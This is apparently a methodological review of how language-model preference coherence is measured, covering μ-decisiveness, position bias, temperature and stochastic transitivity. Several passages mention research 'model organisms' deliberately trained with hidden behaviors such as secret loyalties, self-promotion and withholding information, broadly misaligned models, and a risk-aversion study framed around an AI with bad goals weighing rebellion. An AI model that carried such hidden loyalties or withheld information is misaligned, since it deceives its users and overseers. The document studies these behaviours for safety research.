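The question set comes from Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal research note. The model must choose which of two concepts it feels more positively about, drawn from a list of 500 people, places, objects and ideas. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) use the same procedure in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They ask 12,500 of these questions and read the probabilities of the two answers instead of sampling. They then fit a Thurstone model with the same fixed noise for every concept and average |2P − 1| over its choice probabilities.

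To see how the score works, suppose three items have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and the noise on each has a standard deviation of one. Neighboring items are one unit apart, so the model picks the better one with probability Φ(1/√2), or 0.76, and |2P − 1| is 0.52. For the outer two items, P is 0.92 and |2P − 1| is 0.84. The score is the average of |2P − 1| over the three pairs, which is 0.63.

| Utilities | P for neighboring items | P for the outer two | μ-decisiveness |
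|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 0, 3, 6 | 0.98 | almost 1 | 0.98 |

The ranking and the majority choice in each pair are the same in every row. Only the size of the gaps differs, and that moves the score from 0.36 to 0.98.

The sharp, cyclic chooser from the earlier example scores 0 because the fit gives all its options the same utility. A model whose every answer is a coin toss also scores 0.

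A high score therefore requires both sharp choices and a fairly consistent order, so it is good evidence of both. A low score shows that at least one is missing, but not which one. These studies mostly report drops in the score, which are ambiguous in the same way.

### Models trained to misbehave

Arcadia Alignment tested three collections of "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have some flaw so that they can study it. Models in the first had learned to play characters, such as a poetic or a loving one. Those in the second, AuditBench, have hidden behaviors such as secret loyalties. Those in the third had learned from narrowly harmful examples and become misaligned much more broadly.

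Almost all of these models had a lower μ-decisiveness than the assistant they came from. Among the broadly misaligned models, the drop appeared at every size, though it was smaller for weaker models, which started with lower scores. The researchers interpret the score as a measure of how coherent a model's preferences are. As a check, they confirmed that it rises with capability among ordinary models, although not steadily among the most capable ones. But sharpness also rises with capability, as the average confidence figures in *Utility Engineering* showed, so the check doesn't show whether the score measures coherence or sharpness.

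The note also reports other signs of damage. One AuditBench model, built on Qwen3-14B, used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100% before training. Some models brought up their training material unprompted. Of 18,584 responses from the Qwen models trained on invented documents, 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI system or laboratory that those documents described.

Commenters on the post disputed much of this. One of AuditBench's developers said the team had trained its Qwen models without reasoning, in a new chat format that had no reasoning tags, which would probably account for the broken reasoning. Another commenter argued that small drops on a knowledge exam meant little, that predicting web text is a poor test of an assistant, and that a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. This commenter thought μ-decisiveness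 "maybe points at something real" but called the rest of the evidence quite weak.

If the commenters are right, the case for damage rests largely on μ-decisiveness, but some drops in that score might not be damage. A character trained to be loving could feel warmly about nearly everything and have only mild preferences between pleasant things. Its score would fall even if it ranked all 500 concepts as consistently as before.

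### Adding documents to a finished assistant

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* applies the score to a common way of building such models. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company letters, that describe a world in which the model has a certain trait or a certain claim is true. They then train the model to predict their text. Most researchers do this with a finished assistant, because repeating all of post-training afterwards would be expensive.

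The researchers instead propose "grafting", in which they train the base model on the documents, record how its weights change, and add the same change to the weights of the finished assistant. They installed four hidden behaviors this way, including self-promotion and a concern for animal welfare strong enough to make the model withhold information. They also installed false facts, such as Ed Sheeran winning an Olympic gold medal in the 100 metres. The table gives μ-decisiveness multiplied by 100, as in the paper.

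| Model and training | Original assistant | Assistant trained on documents | Grafted assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, hidden behaviors | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, false facts | 65.3 | 30.6 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, hidden behaviors | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, animal welfare | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

Grafting clearly preserves more of whatever the score measures. Part of the advantage could come from grafting's weaker overall effect. On Llama, the grafted models scored 42.5 out of 100 for showing the intended behavior, compared with 74.6 for the directly trained ones. But a weaker effect can't explain the result for false facts. The researchers stopped direct training early, when the model believed the false facts about as strongly as the grafted one did. By then, the directly trained model's μ-decisiveness had already fallen to 33.1.

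The paper calls the score a measure of "preference coherence", but also states that document training "harms the sharpness of the target model's utility function". A short calculation shows that either a loss of sharpness or a loss of order could produce drops this large.

In the fitted model, |2P − 1| is the probability that a standard normal variable X falls within d/√2 of zero, where d is the gap between two utilities. If the utilities of all the concepts follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, then d/√2 behaves like s times a second, independent standard normal variable Z. The average over all pairs is the probability that |X| is smaller than s|Z|, which is

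μ-decisiveness = (2/π) arctan(s)

By this formula, Qwen's original score of 65.3 corresponds to a spread of 1.65, and its score of 33.4 to a spread of 0.58. Dividing every gap by a little under three would therefore produce the whole drop without changing any concept's rank. For Llama, the divisor would be about 5.4.

A less consistent preference order could cause the same drop. A model could be certain of every answer but contradict its best-fitting ranking on some pairs, scattered at random. By a similar calculation, its score would fall from about 65 to about 33 if the share of contradictory pairs rose from roughly one in twenty to one in four.

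The paper's other measurements suggest that document training does more than add noise. The researchers also asked models whether various people, companies and objects were real or fictional. In the Qwen models with hidden behaviors, the probability of answering "real" stayed at about 91% for real things but rose from 6% to 60% for made-up ones. Added noise alone should have moved both probabilities towards one half. Both did move that way in the models trained on false facts, which is more consistent with noise. These results concern facts, so they don't establish what happened to the models' preferences, but they make it less safe to assume a uniform loss of sharpness.

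To imitate a full training run, the researchers trained the base version of Qwen3-14B a little further on ordinary educational text, then post-trained it on about 200,000 examples. The resulting model had a μ-decisiveness of 17.6, compared with 65.3 for the assistant that Qwen's developers made from the same base model. Differences in post-training can apparently move the score by almost 50 points. We would expect this if heavier post-training sharpens choices, but also if it creates a more consistent preference order.

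### Certain answers with a low score

In one case, the paper gives enough detail to show that hesitant answers did not cause a low score. The researchers tested several versions of Nemotron Super, a 120-billion-parameter model. Besides the fitted score, they list a "raw" score, apparently the same average taken over the answers themselves, and an order consistency score, which reflects how often a choice stays the same when the two options swap places.

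After supervised fine-tuning, the control version had a raw score of 98.2, so it was nearly certain of almost every answer. But its order consistency was only 69.8, and its fitted score was 62. If a model always picks the first option in three pairs out of ten, its choices in those pairs look like coin tosses once the researchers randomize the order. That would limit the fitted score to about 70, however certain the model was. So position bias probably accounts for most of the gap between 98 and 62.

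A second version, whose earlier training included documents about good values, had a fitted score of 57. Its raw score was only 1.1 points lower than the control's, and its order consistency only 0.6 points lower. Both differences seem too small to explain a five-point drop, so this version's choices may really have fit a single ranking less well.

The paper's appendix defines a second statistic, the mean cycle probability. For three concepts a, b and c, with elicited choice probabilities p, it is

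p(a over b) × p(b over c) × p(c over a) + [1 − p(a over b)] × [1 − p(b over c)] × [1 − p(c over a)]

This is the chance that three independent answers form a cycle in either direction. The researchers average it over 1,000 sets of three adjacent concepts in the fitted ranking.

This cycle rate changes with sharpness, as does any cycle rate based on single answers, so it doesn't provide the independent check on order that μ-decisiveness lacks. Using neighbors makes it even harder to interpret. With 500 concepts on one scale, neighbors have nearly equal utilities, so a model that fitted the scale perfectly would choose between them almost at random and get a value close to the 25% expected from a model with no preferences. A value well below 25%, however, would show that the model orders even closely ranked concepts fairly consistently.

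### Reading an answer without the reasoning

The researchers also grafted the animal-welfare behavior onto OLMo-3-32B, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Before grafting, the final Instruct version scored 61.3 and the final Think version, which normally reasons before it answers, scored 33.2. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that training a model to reason makes its preferences much less coherent.

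The measurement method is a more likely explanation for at least part of the difference. The score uses the probabilities the model gives the answer tokens without reasoning first. A model trained to reason before answering may not have settled on an answer at that point, in which case those probabilities would be weak evidence of what it would choose after reasoning.

The questions about real and fictional things support the same conclusion. When *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* read the answers from token probabilities, the Think version gave well-known fictional things a 32% chance of being real, compared with 5% for the Instruct version. When the models wrote their own answers and a judge classified them, the figures were 4% for Think and 2% for Instruct. All-or-nothing verdicts could hide some uncertainty, but the Think version could evidently identify fictional things far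 better than its token probabilities indicated. The researchers suspect that OLMo's chat format and its use of reasoning tokens caused the discrepancy, and for these belief questions they compare only versions of the same checkpoint on the Think branch.

The same caution seems sensible for preferences. In an experiment with gambles, Ge and colleagues counted sampled answers and found that models trained to reason were generally more decisive than conversational ones. A direct test would be to let OLMo's Think version reason, record its final choice many times for each pair, and fit the utilities to those choices.

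Comparisons within a single checkpoint are safer because they use the same reading method. On the final Instruct checkpoint, the score started at 61.3. It fell to between 31.9 and 44.2 with changes learned from the documents after post-training had begun, and was 63.4 with the graft. On the final Think checkpoint, the score started at 33.2, fell to between 18.0 and 21.6 with the later changes, and was 35.3 with the graft.

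The scores at earlier checkpoints would be more useful for the question of sharpening, because they could show how the score develops over ordinary post-training. The paper plots these scores, but its text gives only the differences between versions. After supervised fine-tuning and after preference optimization, on both branches, the graft scored 0 to 2.9 points above the unmodified checkpoint, and the other versions scored 14 to 27 points below it.

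### Extra questions that can separate order from sharpness

Dhoot and colleagues collected data that make it easier to distinguish a loss of order in a model's preferences from a loss of sharpness. They wanted to make models averse to risk because they theorized that a cautious AI with bad goals would rather accept a modest payment for cooperating than gamble on rebelling. They wrote a "constitution", a list of traits such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and gave it to one copy of a model. They then trained a second copy, without the constitution, to respond as the first one did.

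After the 12,500 main comparisons, they asked three further sets of questions:

- They repeated 500 pairs with the options in the opposite order. A model with a clear preference should pick the same concept again.
- They asked 500 pairs in a negative form. A model that feels more positively about one concept should now pick the other.
- They asked about 1,000 sets of three concepts, to test for transitivity.

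If training only shrank all the log-odds by the same factor, no majority choice would change in any of these tests, because the researchers read exact probabilities. If training scrambled the ranking of the options, majority choices would change and contradict each other. In the swapped pairs, however, training could weaken a preference without weakening the bias towards the first option. Suppose a model's preference for a kayak over a horse adds 2 to the log-odds and its bias adds 1. It picks the kayak in either position. If training weakens the preference to 0.8 but leaves the bias alone, the model picks whichever comes first, even though it still favors the kayak on average. Order consistency can therefore fall when preferences weaken but the ranking stays the same.

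Dhoot and colleagues base their conclusion on transitivity, which they report as one minus the share of pairwise preferences that go against the fitted ranking, with more weight on confident preferences. The table shows that share itself, and the "after" columns give averages over the twelve risk-averse versions of each model.

| Model | μ-decisiveness before (× 100) | After | Preferences against the ranking before | After |
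|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0 | 46.2 | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.7 | 60.8 | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 84.9 | 78.9 | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.1 | 89.1 | 5.1% | 4.5% |

They conclude that training weakened the Qwen models' preferences without making them less coherent, although the same appendix elsewhere calls the drop a "loss of coherence", which shows how easily the two are confused. The figures for Qwen3.5-9B support this conclusion. If a loss of coherence alone had lowered its score from 59 to 46, the share of contradictory preferences should have roughly doubled, from about 8% to about 16% in a model certain of every answer. The actual share rose by less than one percentage point.

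A control experiment separates the two even more clearly. The researchers trained some models on an unrelated constitution about a person who looks after a small-town mineral collection. After this training, Qwen3.8-27B's μ-decisiveness fell from 68.7 to 61.1, but the share of its preferences that contradicted its ranking also fell, from 3.6% to 2.8%. Its preferences therefore became less coherent by the first measure but slightly more coherent by the second.

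The transitivity score may still understate how much order the models lost. If each preference is weighted by |2P − 1|, one with log-odds of 1 gets 48% as much weight as one with log-odds of 4. If training halves both log-odds, the weaker preference gets only 32% as much weight as the stronger one. Contradictions probably occur mostly between closely ranked concepts, where preferences are weak, so a uniform loss of sharpness would improve the score. Yet all twelve risk-averse versions of Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B had slightly worse transitivity scores than the original models, so these two models probably lost some order as well as sharpness.

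## Temperature, repeated sampling and the order of the options

Dhoot and colleagues could check for a loss of order because they read exact choice probabilities from open-weight models. Researchers who test closed models usually have to count sampled answers instead, often at a temperature the provider has fixed. The way researchers measure choices affects how sharp and how coherent the model appears.

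### One answer, many answers or token probabilities

The method that takes the least compute is to ask each question once at temperature 0. If the answer is a single letter, this gives the majority choice for that exact prompt, except in near-ties, where rounding errors can change the result. It does not measure sharpness, because even the smallest lead decides the answer. Any cycles are cycles in the majority choices, but they may include pairs where the model barely has a preference.

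Sampling many answers at temperature 1 gives a rough estimate of how often a model departs from its majority choice. If all ten answers are A, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of A runs from 0.69 to 1. At 0.69, ten A's in a row would occur about 2.5% of the time. A model with a true probability of 0.9 gives ten A's in a row 35% of the time, and one at 0.999 does so 99% of the time. If those probabilities held for every pair, an ordered model would have a cycle rate of 9% at 0.9 and 0.1% at 0.999. Ruling out probabilities below 0.99 for one pair would take about 370 identical answers. Average sharpness is easier to estimate because researchers can pool the pairs. If each of 100 pairs gives ten identical answers, the average probability is almost certainly above 0.99.

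PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents* tested GPT-4o mini on office decisions, such as where to send a support ticket. For each combination of case and system prompt, the model chose from 15 menus, each containing two or three of five possible actions. With one answer per menu at temperature 0, the model's choices fitted a single strict ranking in 74% to 92% of combinations, depending on the type of task. With 20 answers per menu at temperature 0.7, the pass rates were 12 to 34 percentage points lower.

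PrefGraph concludes that sampling reveals inconsistencies that single answers miss. But it tested the sampled answers differently, by checking whether their frequencies fitted a random utility model. A consistent chooser can fail that test by chance. In a random utility model, adding an option to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. If a language model picks A in 19 of 20 answers from {A, B} and in all 20 from {A, B, C}, one stray answer has broken this rule.

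Only 8% to 12% of the menus produced mixed answers, which PrefGraph takes as evidence that the contradictions are "structural, not noise". That is plausible but doesn't quite follow, because at that rate a set of 15 menus contains, on average, one or two with mixed answers. Those could be enough to account for the 8% to 26% of combinations that failed at temperature 0. Checking whether the contradictions involve the mixed menus would settle the question.

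Token probabilities have no sampling error, and for a one-letter answer a single pass through the model gives the choice probability at every temperature. Researchers still have to find all the tokens that represent each answer, since a tokenizer may list "A" with and without a leading space as separate entries. For Llama 3.1, Buchanan and Foster added up the probabilities of seven tokens for "A" and eight for "B". The larger drawback is that token probabilities only describe what the model would answer immediately.

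Researchers can also ask a model to write out its own probabilities. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had models spread probability over 300 airports as travel destinations. They repeated each prompt up to 20 times at a temperature of 0.2, and replicated the experiments at temperature 0. The most likely destinations settled after a few repetitions, but Llama models of different sizes gave very different distributions. This method suits long lists of options, where Huang and colleagues found the alternatives impractical. However, a model that writes "60% Denver" may not pick Denver in 60% of forced choices, so stated probabilities are weak evidence of how concentrated its choices are.

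### What the leading models still allow

Providers have removed most of these options for several leading models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and the related sampling settings. Reasoning is always on, and the interface rejects requests that start the model's answer, so researchers can't supply "I choose Option" for the model to complete. Researchers can turn reasoning off in the older Claude Opus 5, but the same sampling restrictions apply. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, temperature must be 1 or left unset on Amazon's cloud service.

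OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from "low" to "max", and no option to turn reasoning off. LiteLLM's *gpt 6 astra*, a guide for users of a software library, says the model does not accept a temperature setting while it reasons. EvoLink, a vendor, says the model also rejects requests for token probabilities. An error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, likewise reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Some older models do return token probabilities. One user in the thread still got them from GPT-5.1, and Buchanan and Foster got them from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

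A fixed sampling setting can also distort the counts. Kimi doesn't let users change the temperature or top-p of its hosted K2.6 model, and top-p is set to 0.95. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least that value. If a model answers with one letter and gives "A" a probability of 0.96, a top-p of 0.95 discards every other token, so the model answers "A" every time. Buchanan and Foster set top-p to 1 to prevent this.

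### Why the first token can mislead

As with OLMo's Think version, a first-token reading of a reasoning model may not match what the model would choose after reasoning. Reading the answer's token probability after one stretch of reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. The choice probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might write:

P(A) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(A | reasoning)

Suppose a model reasons before answering, and its reasoning leads to A in 60% of runs and to B in 40%. If the reasoning nearly settles the answer each time, the answer token will have a probability near 1 in any single run, even though the model's overall probability of choosing A is 0.6. Researchers can estimate that 0.6 only by repeating the whole run, including the reasoning.

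Lowering the temperature can also reverse such a model's majority choice. Suppose the model begins its reasoning in one of three ways. The most likely opening, with probability 0.4, always leads to B, while the other two, with probability 0.3 each, always lead to A. At temperature 1 the model picks A 60% of the time. At temperature 0 it always uses the most likely opening and so picks B. If temperature affects only the choice of opening, the majority switches from A to B when the temperature falls below about 0.42.

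### How position bias can hide a preference

Let d be a model's log-odds of choosing a kayak over a horse if position had no effect, and let b be the amount that coming first adds to an option's log-odds. The kayak's log-odds are then d + b when it comes first and d − b when it comes second. The table uses d = 0.5 and b = 1, a mild preference with a stronger position bias.

| | Kayak first | Kayak second | Average |
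|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds at T = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Log-odds at T = 0.1 | 15 | −5 | 5 |
| Probability at T = 0.1 | almost 1 | 0.007 | 0.50 |

At temperature 1, averaging the probabilities from the two option orders gives 0.60, close to the 0.62 that the model would show without position bias. At temperature 0.1, the average is 0.50, so the preference seems to have vanished. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers the preference, because the position bias cancels exactly. The average log-odds are 0.5 at temperature 1 and 5 at temperature 0.1, which is the same preference divided by the temperature. Buchanan and Foster correct their data by averaging log-odds.

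The correction needs token probabilities, or a temperature high enough for both answers to appear in each order. At temperature 0.1, the model picks the kayak only about once in 150 answers when it is listed second. With ten answers per order, the model would almost certainly pick the kayak all ten times when it is listed first and the horse all ten times when the order is reversed. Nobody could tell from those answers whether the model had a preference.

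As the temperature falls, the averaged probability approaches 0 or 1 if the preference is stronger than the bias, and one half if the bias is stronger. Post-training that multiplied every log-odds by the same number greater than 1 would have the same effect. Some pairs would become firm choices and others apparent ties, so measured sharpness can fall on some pairs even as the model becomes more predictable on every prompt.

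Buchanan and Foster counted how often seven open-weight models picked the same position when shown two portfolios in both orders. When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, this never happened in 1,260 comparisons. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% where the researchers had matched the two portfolios on the model's own estimated utility. The average strength of preference, in corrected log-odds, was 6.1, 4.2 and 1.8 in the three groups. Position therefore decides the choice mostly when the preference is weak, as the formula predicts.

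Position can matter more in other tasks. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines experiments in which models chose between human-written and model-written texts. Across 27 runs, models chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, and position decided a median of 40% of the items. In two runs of the same test on the same day, GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11% and 49% of the time, so the bias may not be stable within one model. Excluding the items decided by position changed individual results by 0.145 on average but barely affected the study's overall comparison.

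Dropping such items keeps only the pairs where the preference outweighs the bias. The data would no longer include the mild preference for the kayak, and the remaining choices would make the model look more decisive than it is.

Some apparent position bias is a bias toward a particular letter. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that an option's letter has a larger effect than its position. If the first option is always labelled "A", swapping the options cancels both biases. *GYROval* considers this the only workable remedy when a provider returns just text, since neither telling the model that the order is random nor letting it reason first removes the bias.

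Reasoning may even make the bias worse. Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their thinking before choosing a portfolio. This also made the models respond more strongly to differences in return, so part of the larger bias could be general sharpening. Dividing the bias by the effect of one percentage point of expected return adjusts for this and gives the extra return that would offset the bias, other things being equal.

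| Model | Bias in log-odds, without reasoning | With reasoning | Bias in points of return, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

The bias, measured in points of return, grew in all four models, and in Qwen3 8B it switched to the second option. Uniform sharpening would have left it unchanged. The models are small and were not running in a dedicated reasoning mode, so the result may not carry over to leading models.

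### Does always answering "A" mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues argue instead that when a model must choose between two options it values equally, position bias (always answering "A") is a learned way to express indifference. When they offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it answered "A" whichever came first. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000.

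A fixed bias would produce the same answers. Suppose the bias always adds 5 to the log-odds of "A", and the model's log-odds of preferring the money are −10 for $1,000, 1 for $3,000 and 10 for $10,000.

| Amount | Probability of choosing the money as option A | As option B | GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.007 | almost 0 | the car both times |
| $3,000 | 0.998 | 0.02 | "A" both times |
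| $10,000 | almost 1 | 0.993 | the money both times |

Without the bias, this imaginary model would choose $3,000 over the car 73% of the time, so it is not indifferent between them. The example shows that GPT-4o has some preference between money and cars and that the two are closest in value around $3,000, but it does not show that GPT-4o is expressing indifference.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better after they averaged the choices over both orders of the options. They call this strong evidence for their interpretation. But averaging should improve the fit whatever causes the order bias, because it stops the bias from being counted as a preference.

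Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by checking whether the bias changes with the strength of the preference. A fixed bias should be equally large for every pair, while a way of expressing indifference should appear only when the options are about equally good. Buchanan and Foster also asked models to choose between two identical portfolios. They scored these answers as 2/(1 + exp(|log-odds|)), averaged over 170 portfolios. Qwen3 14B scored 0.0009, which implies that it favored one label by at least 7.7 in log-odds on average. Its average bias in ordinary comparisons was only 1.4. A fixed bias can't explain that difference, but a habit of choosing one label when the options don't differ could.

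Llama 3.1 8B shows much less sign of such a habit. Its score for identical portfolios was 0.84, which corresponds to a bias of roughly 0.3, compared with a bias of 0.2 in ordinary comparisons. The indifference explanation may therefore be right for only some models. Identical options are also a special case, since a model could detect that the two descriptions match and respond differently than it would to different options of equal value. A better test would vary the sum of money in small steps on an open-weight model and measure the log-odds in both orders at every step.

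The answer affects how researchers should record these choices. A probability of one half is correct if the model is indifferent but wrong if a fixed bias is hiding a preference, and this error becomes more common as the model's choices become less random.

Mazeika and colleagues also report that order effects become rarer in larger models. Uniform sharpening could not cause this, because multiplying d and b by the same number doesn't change which is larger. But they infer the trend from a rise in average confidence, and sharper choices would also raise confidence in pairs where the preference is already stronger than the bias. Counting the pairs in which the same letter wins in both orders would be a cleaner test.

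### Averaging over wordings

Many researchers ask each question in several wordings and average the results, so that the outcome doesn't depend on a single phrasing. Suppose a model picks A over B with probability 0.95 under one wording and 0.4 under each of two others. The average is 0.58, so A appears to be its majority choice. Near temperature 0, the three probabilities become 1, 0 and 0, so the average falls to 0.33 and B becomes the majority choice.

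The flip occurs at a temperature of about 0.37, even though the model and its majority choice under each wording stay the same. At temperature 1, the wording where the model is surest has more weight in the average, while near temperature 0 all wordings count equally. Temperature therefore can't change the majority choice in a one-letter answer to a single prompt, but it can change which option wins when the results are averaged over three or more wordings.

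When a choice probability is averaged over two prompts, changing the temperature can't move the average from one side of one half to the other. The average is above one half exactly when the two log-odds add up to more than zero, and dividing both by the same temperature doesn't change the sign of their sum. Averaging over the two orders of a pair can therefore hide a preference but can't reverse it.

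A reversal in the averages could also create or remove a preference cycle. If post-training moved every choice probability closer to 0 or 1 without changing the majority choice under any wording, a study that averages probabilities over three wordings might still report that the model's preferences had changed or become less transitive.

Averaging log-odds prevents this, because temperature rescales them all by the same factor. In this example the average is 0.71, which favors A at every temperature. But this rule gives extreme answers more weight. If the probability of A is 0.9999 under one wording and 0.1 under two others, the average log-odds favor A, although the model picks B with probability 0.9 under two of the three wordings. Researchers have to decide whether a sure answer should count for more than a hesitant one, and it seems best to report the wordings separately when the rules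 disagree.

### Comparing models at equal sharpness

If differences in sharpness distort a comparison between two models, one remedy is to equalize their sharpness before scoring them. Suppose model 1 has a perfectly consistent order but follows it only 70% of the time on each pair. Model 2 makes its majority choice 99% of the time, but a tenth of its triples are truly cyclic. Model 1's cycle rate is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Model 2's is 0.106, so model 2 looks about twice as coherent.

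A probability of 0.7 corresponds to log-odds of 0.85, and a probability of 0.99 to log-odds of 4.60. Dividing 0.85 by 4.60 gives 0.18, so lowering model 1's temperature to about 0.18 makes it as sharp as model 2.

| | Model 1 (always ordered) | Model 2 (a tenth of triples cyclic) |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle rate as first tested | 0.21 | 0.106 |
| Both at 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.106 |
| Both at 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.226 |

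At equal sharpness the ranking reverses, and model 1 correctly ranks as more coherent. Raising model 2's temperature to about 5.4 instead (last row) also puts the models in the right order, but noise almost hides the difference. Researchers would need about 10,000 independent triples per model for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, compared with about 90 when both models are sharp. It is therefore better to sharpen the less decisive model than to raise the other's temperature.

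If researchers have token probabilities for both models, they can read the majority choices directly and don't need to match temperatures to count cycles. Matching is more useful when one model only returns sampled answers, or for scores that depend on noise, such as utility fit. But it requires control over the temperature of at least one model, preferably the less decisive one. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, can only be the model whose temperature stays fixed. It also produces reasoning before its answers, so comparing them with another model's immediate answers would mix a difference in reasoning with any difference in coherence.

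Two models matched on average sharpness can still differ in how often noise produces cycles. The earlier example, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, has an average of 0.8 and a cycle rate of 33%. With the same average, the rate is 16% if a model picks the higher-ranked option with probability 0.8 in every pair, and 9% if the probabilities are 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 1 for A over C. Researchers should therefore also compare how sharpness varies across pairs, or repeat the comparison at several temperatures.

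Position bias makes it even harder to match models. With d = 0.5 and b = 1, the probability averaged over both orders never rises above about 0.61, whatever the temperature. Researchers who try to match models on this average could keep lowering the temperature and only create more ties, so they should first remove the bias from the log-odds.

Matching also assumes that sharpness is a nuisance. Anyone who counts reliability as part of coherence will want the original cycle rates too.

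## Transitivity tests that a change of temperature cannot alter

Researchers don't need to match two models on sharpness if they test a property that stays the same at every temperature. Several such properties come from psychology and economics, where researchers needed a version of transitivity for people whose answers to the same question vary.

### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

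P(A, B) is the probability of picking A over B. If P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least one half, stochastic transitivity sets a minimum for P(A, C). *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistics, lists three versions of stochastic transitivity. The table's examples use P(A, B) = 0.9 and P(B, C) = 0.7.

| Version | P(A, C) must be at least | Example that meets it but no stricter version |
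|---|---|---|
| Weak | one half | 0.6 |
| Moderate | the smaller of P(A, B) and P(B, C) | 0.8 |
| Strong | the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C) | 0.95 |

Weak stochastic transitivity only requires that the majority choices form an order, possibly with ties. The moderate and strong versions also set a minimum probability of choosing A over C when the model prefers A to B and B to C. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) arranges the usual models of pairwise comparisons in a hierarchy, in which the Bradley-Terry model and the equal-variance Thurstone model satisfy the strong version. The strong version implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one.

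The three versions correspond to different assumptions about noise. *Is Complexity the Problem?* writes the choice probability as an increasing function of

[U(A) − U(B)] / c(A, B)

where c is the difficulty of comparing the two options. Two laptops that differ only in color are easy to compare, while two with different operating systems, speeds and storage are hard. If c is the same for every pair, strong transitivity holds. If c can take any positive value for any pair, only weak transitivity is guaranteed. Moderate transitivity holds when c behaves like a distance, so that c(A, C) is never more than c(A, B) + c(B, C).

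A Thurstone model with a separate variance for each option, like the one in *Utility Engineering*, belongs in the moderate group. Its c(A, B) is √[σ²(A) + σ²(B)], which satisfies the triangle inequality, so c(A, C) is at most c(A, B) + c(B, C). The utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C. The ratio of utility gap to c for A and C therefore can't be lower than both of the other ratios.

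### Why temperature leaves all three unchanged

If researchers ask about each pair in one fixed prompt and the model answers with a single letter, temperature only divides the log-odds, so each probability stays on the same side of one half. The pairs also keep their ranking by probability, because dividing all the log-odds by the same temperature preserves their order, and probability rises with log-odds.

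The three versions of transitivity depend only on how probabilities compare with one half and with each other, so each version holds at every positive temperature or at none. The table shows this for a model that satisfies the moderate version but not the strong one.

| Temperature | P(A, B) | P(B, C) | P(A, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
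| 0.1 | almost 1 | 0.9998 | 0.999999 |

The same proof covers post-training that multiplies every log-odds by the same positive number. It also covers uneven sharpening, as long as a single increasing function maps every old log-odds to its new value and maps zero to zero. If a base model violates one of these transitivity conditions and its post-trained version satisfies it, training must have done more than sharpen the choices in this way.

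The proof doesn't cover models that reason before answering. It also doesn't fully cover probabilities averaged over several prompts, because changing the temperature can change their ranking. Averaging log-odds instead avoids that problem.

A change of temperature also preserves a stricter property, log-odds additivity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over C equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles all three log-odds, so 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 + 4 = 6. An equal-variance Thurstone model that fits a language model's choices perfectly at one temperature will fit slightly worse at another, because temperature rescales log-odds and the Thurstone model uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

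Buchanan and Foster, for example, used a score that doesn't depend on sharpness. They took sets of three portfolios in which the model's majority choices ranked A over B and B over C, and counted how often the model also favored A over C. Guessing would score 0.5. They also estimated each model's scale, which is how much one percentage point of utility raises the log-odds.

| Open-weight model | Scale | Transitivity score |
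|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.994 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.986 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.311 | 0.957 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.632 | 0.983 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.968 |

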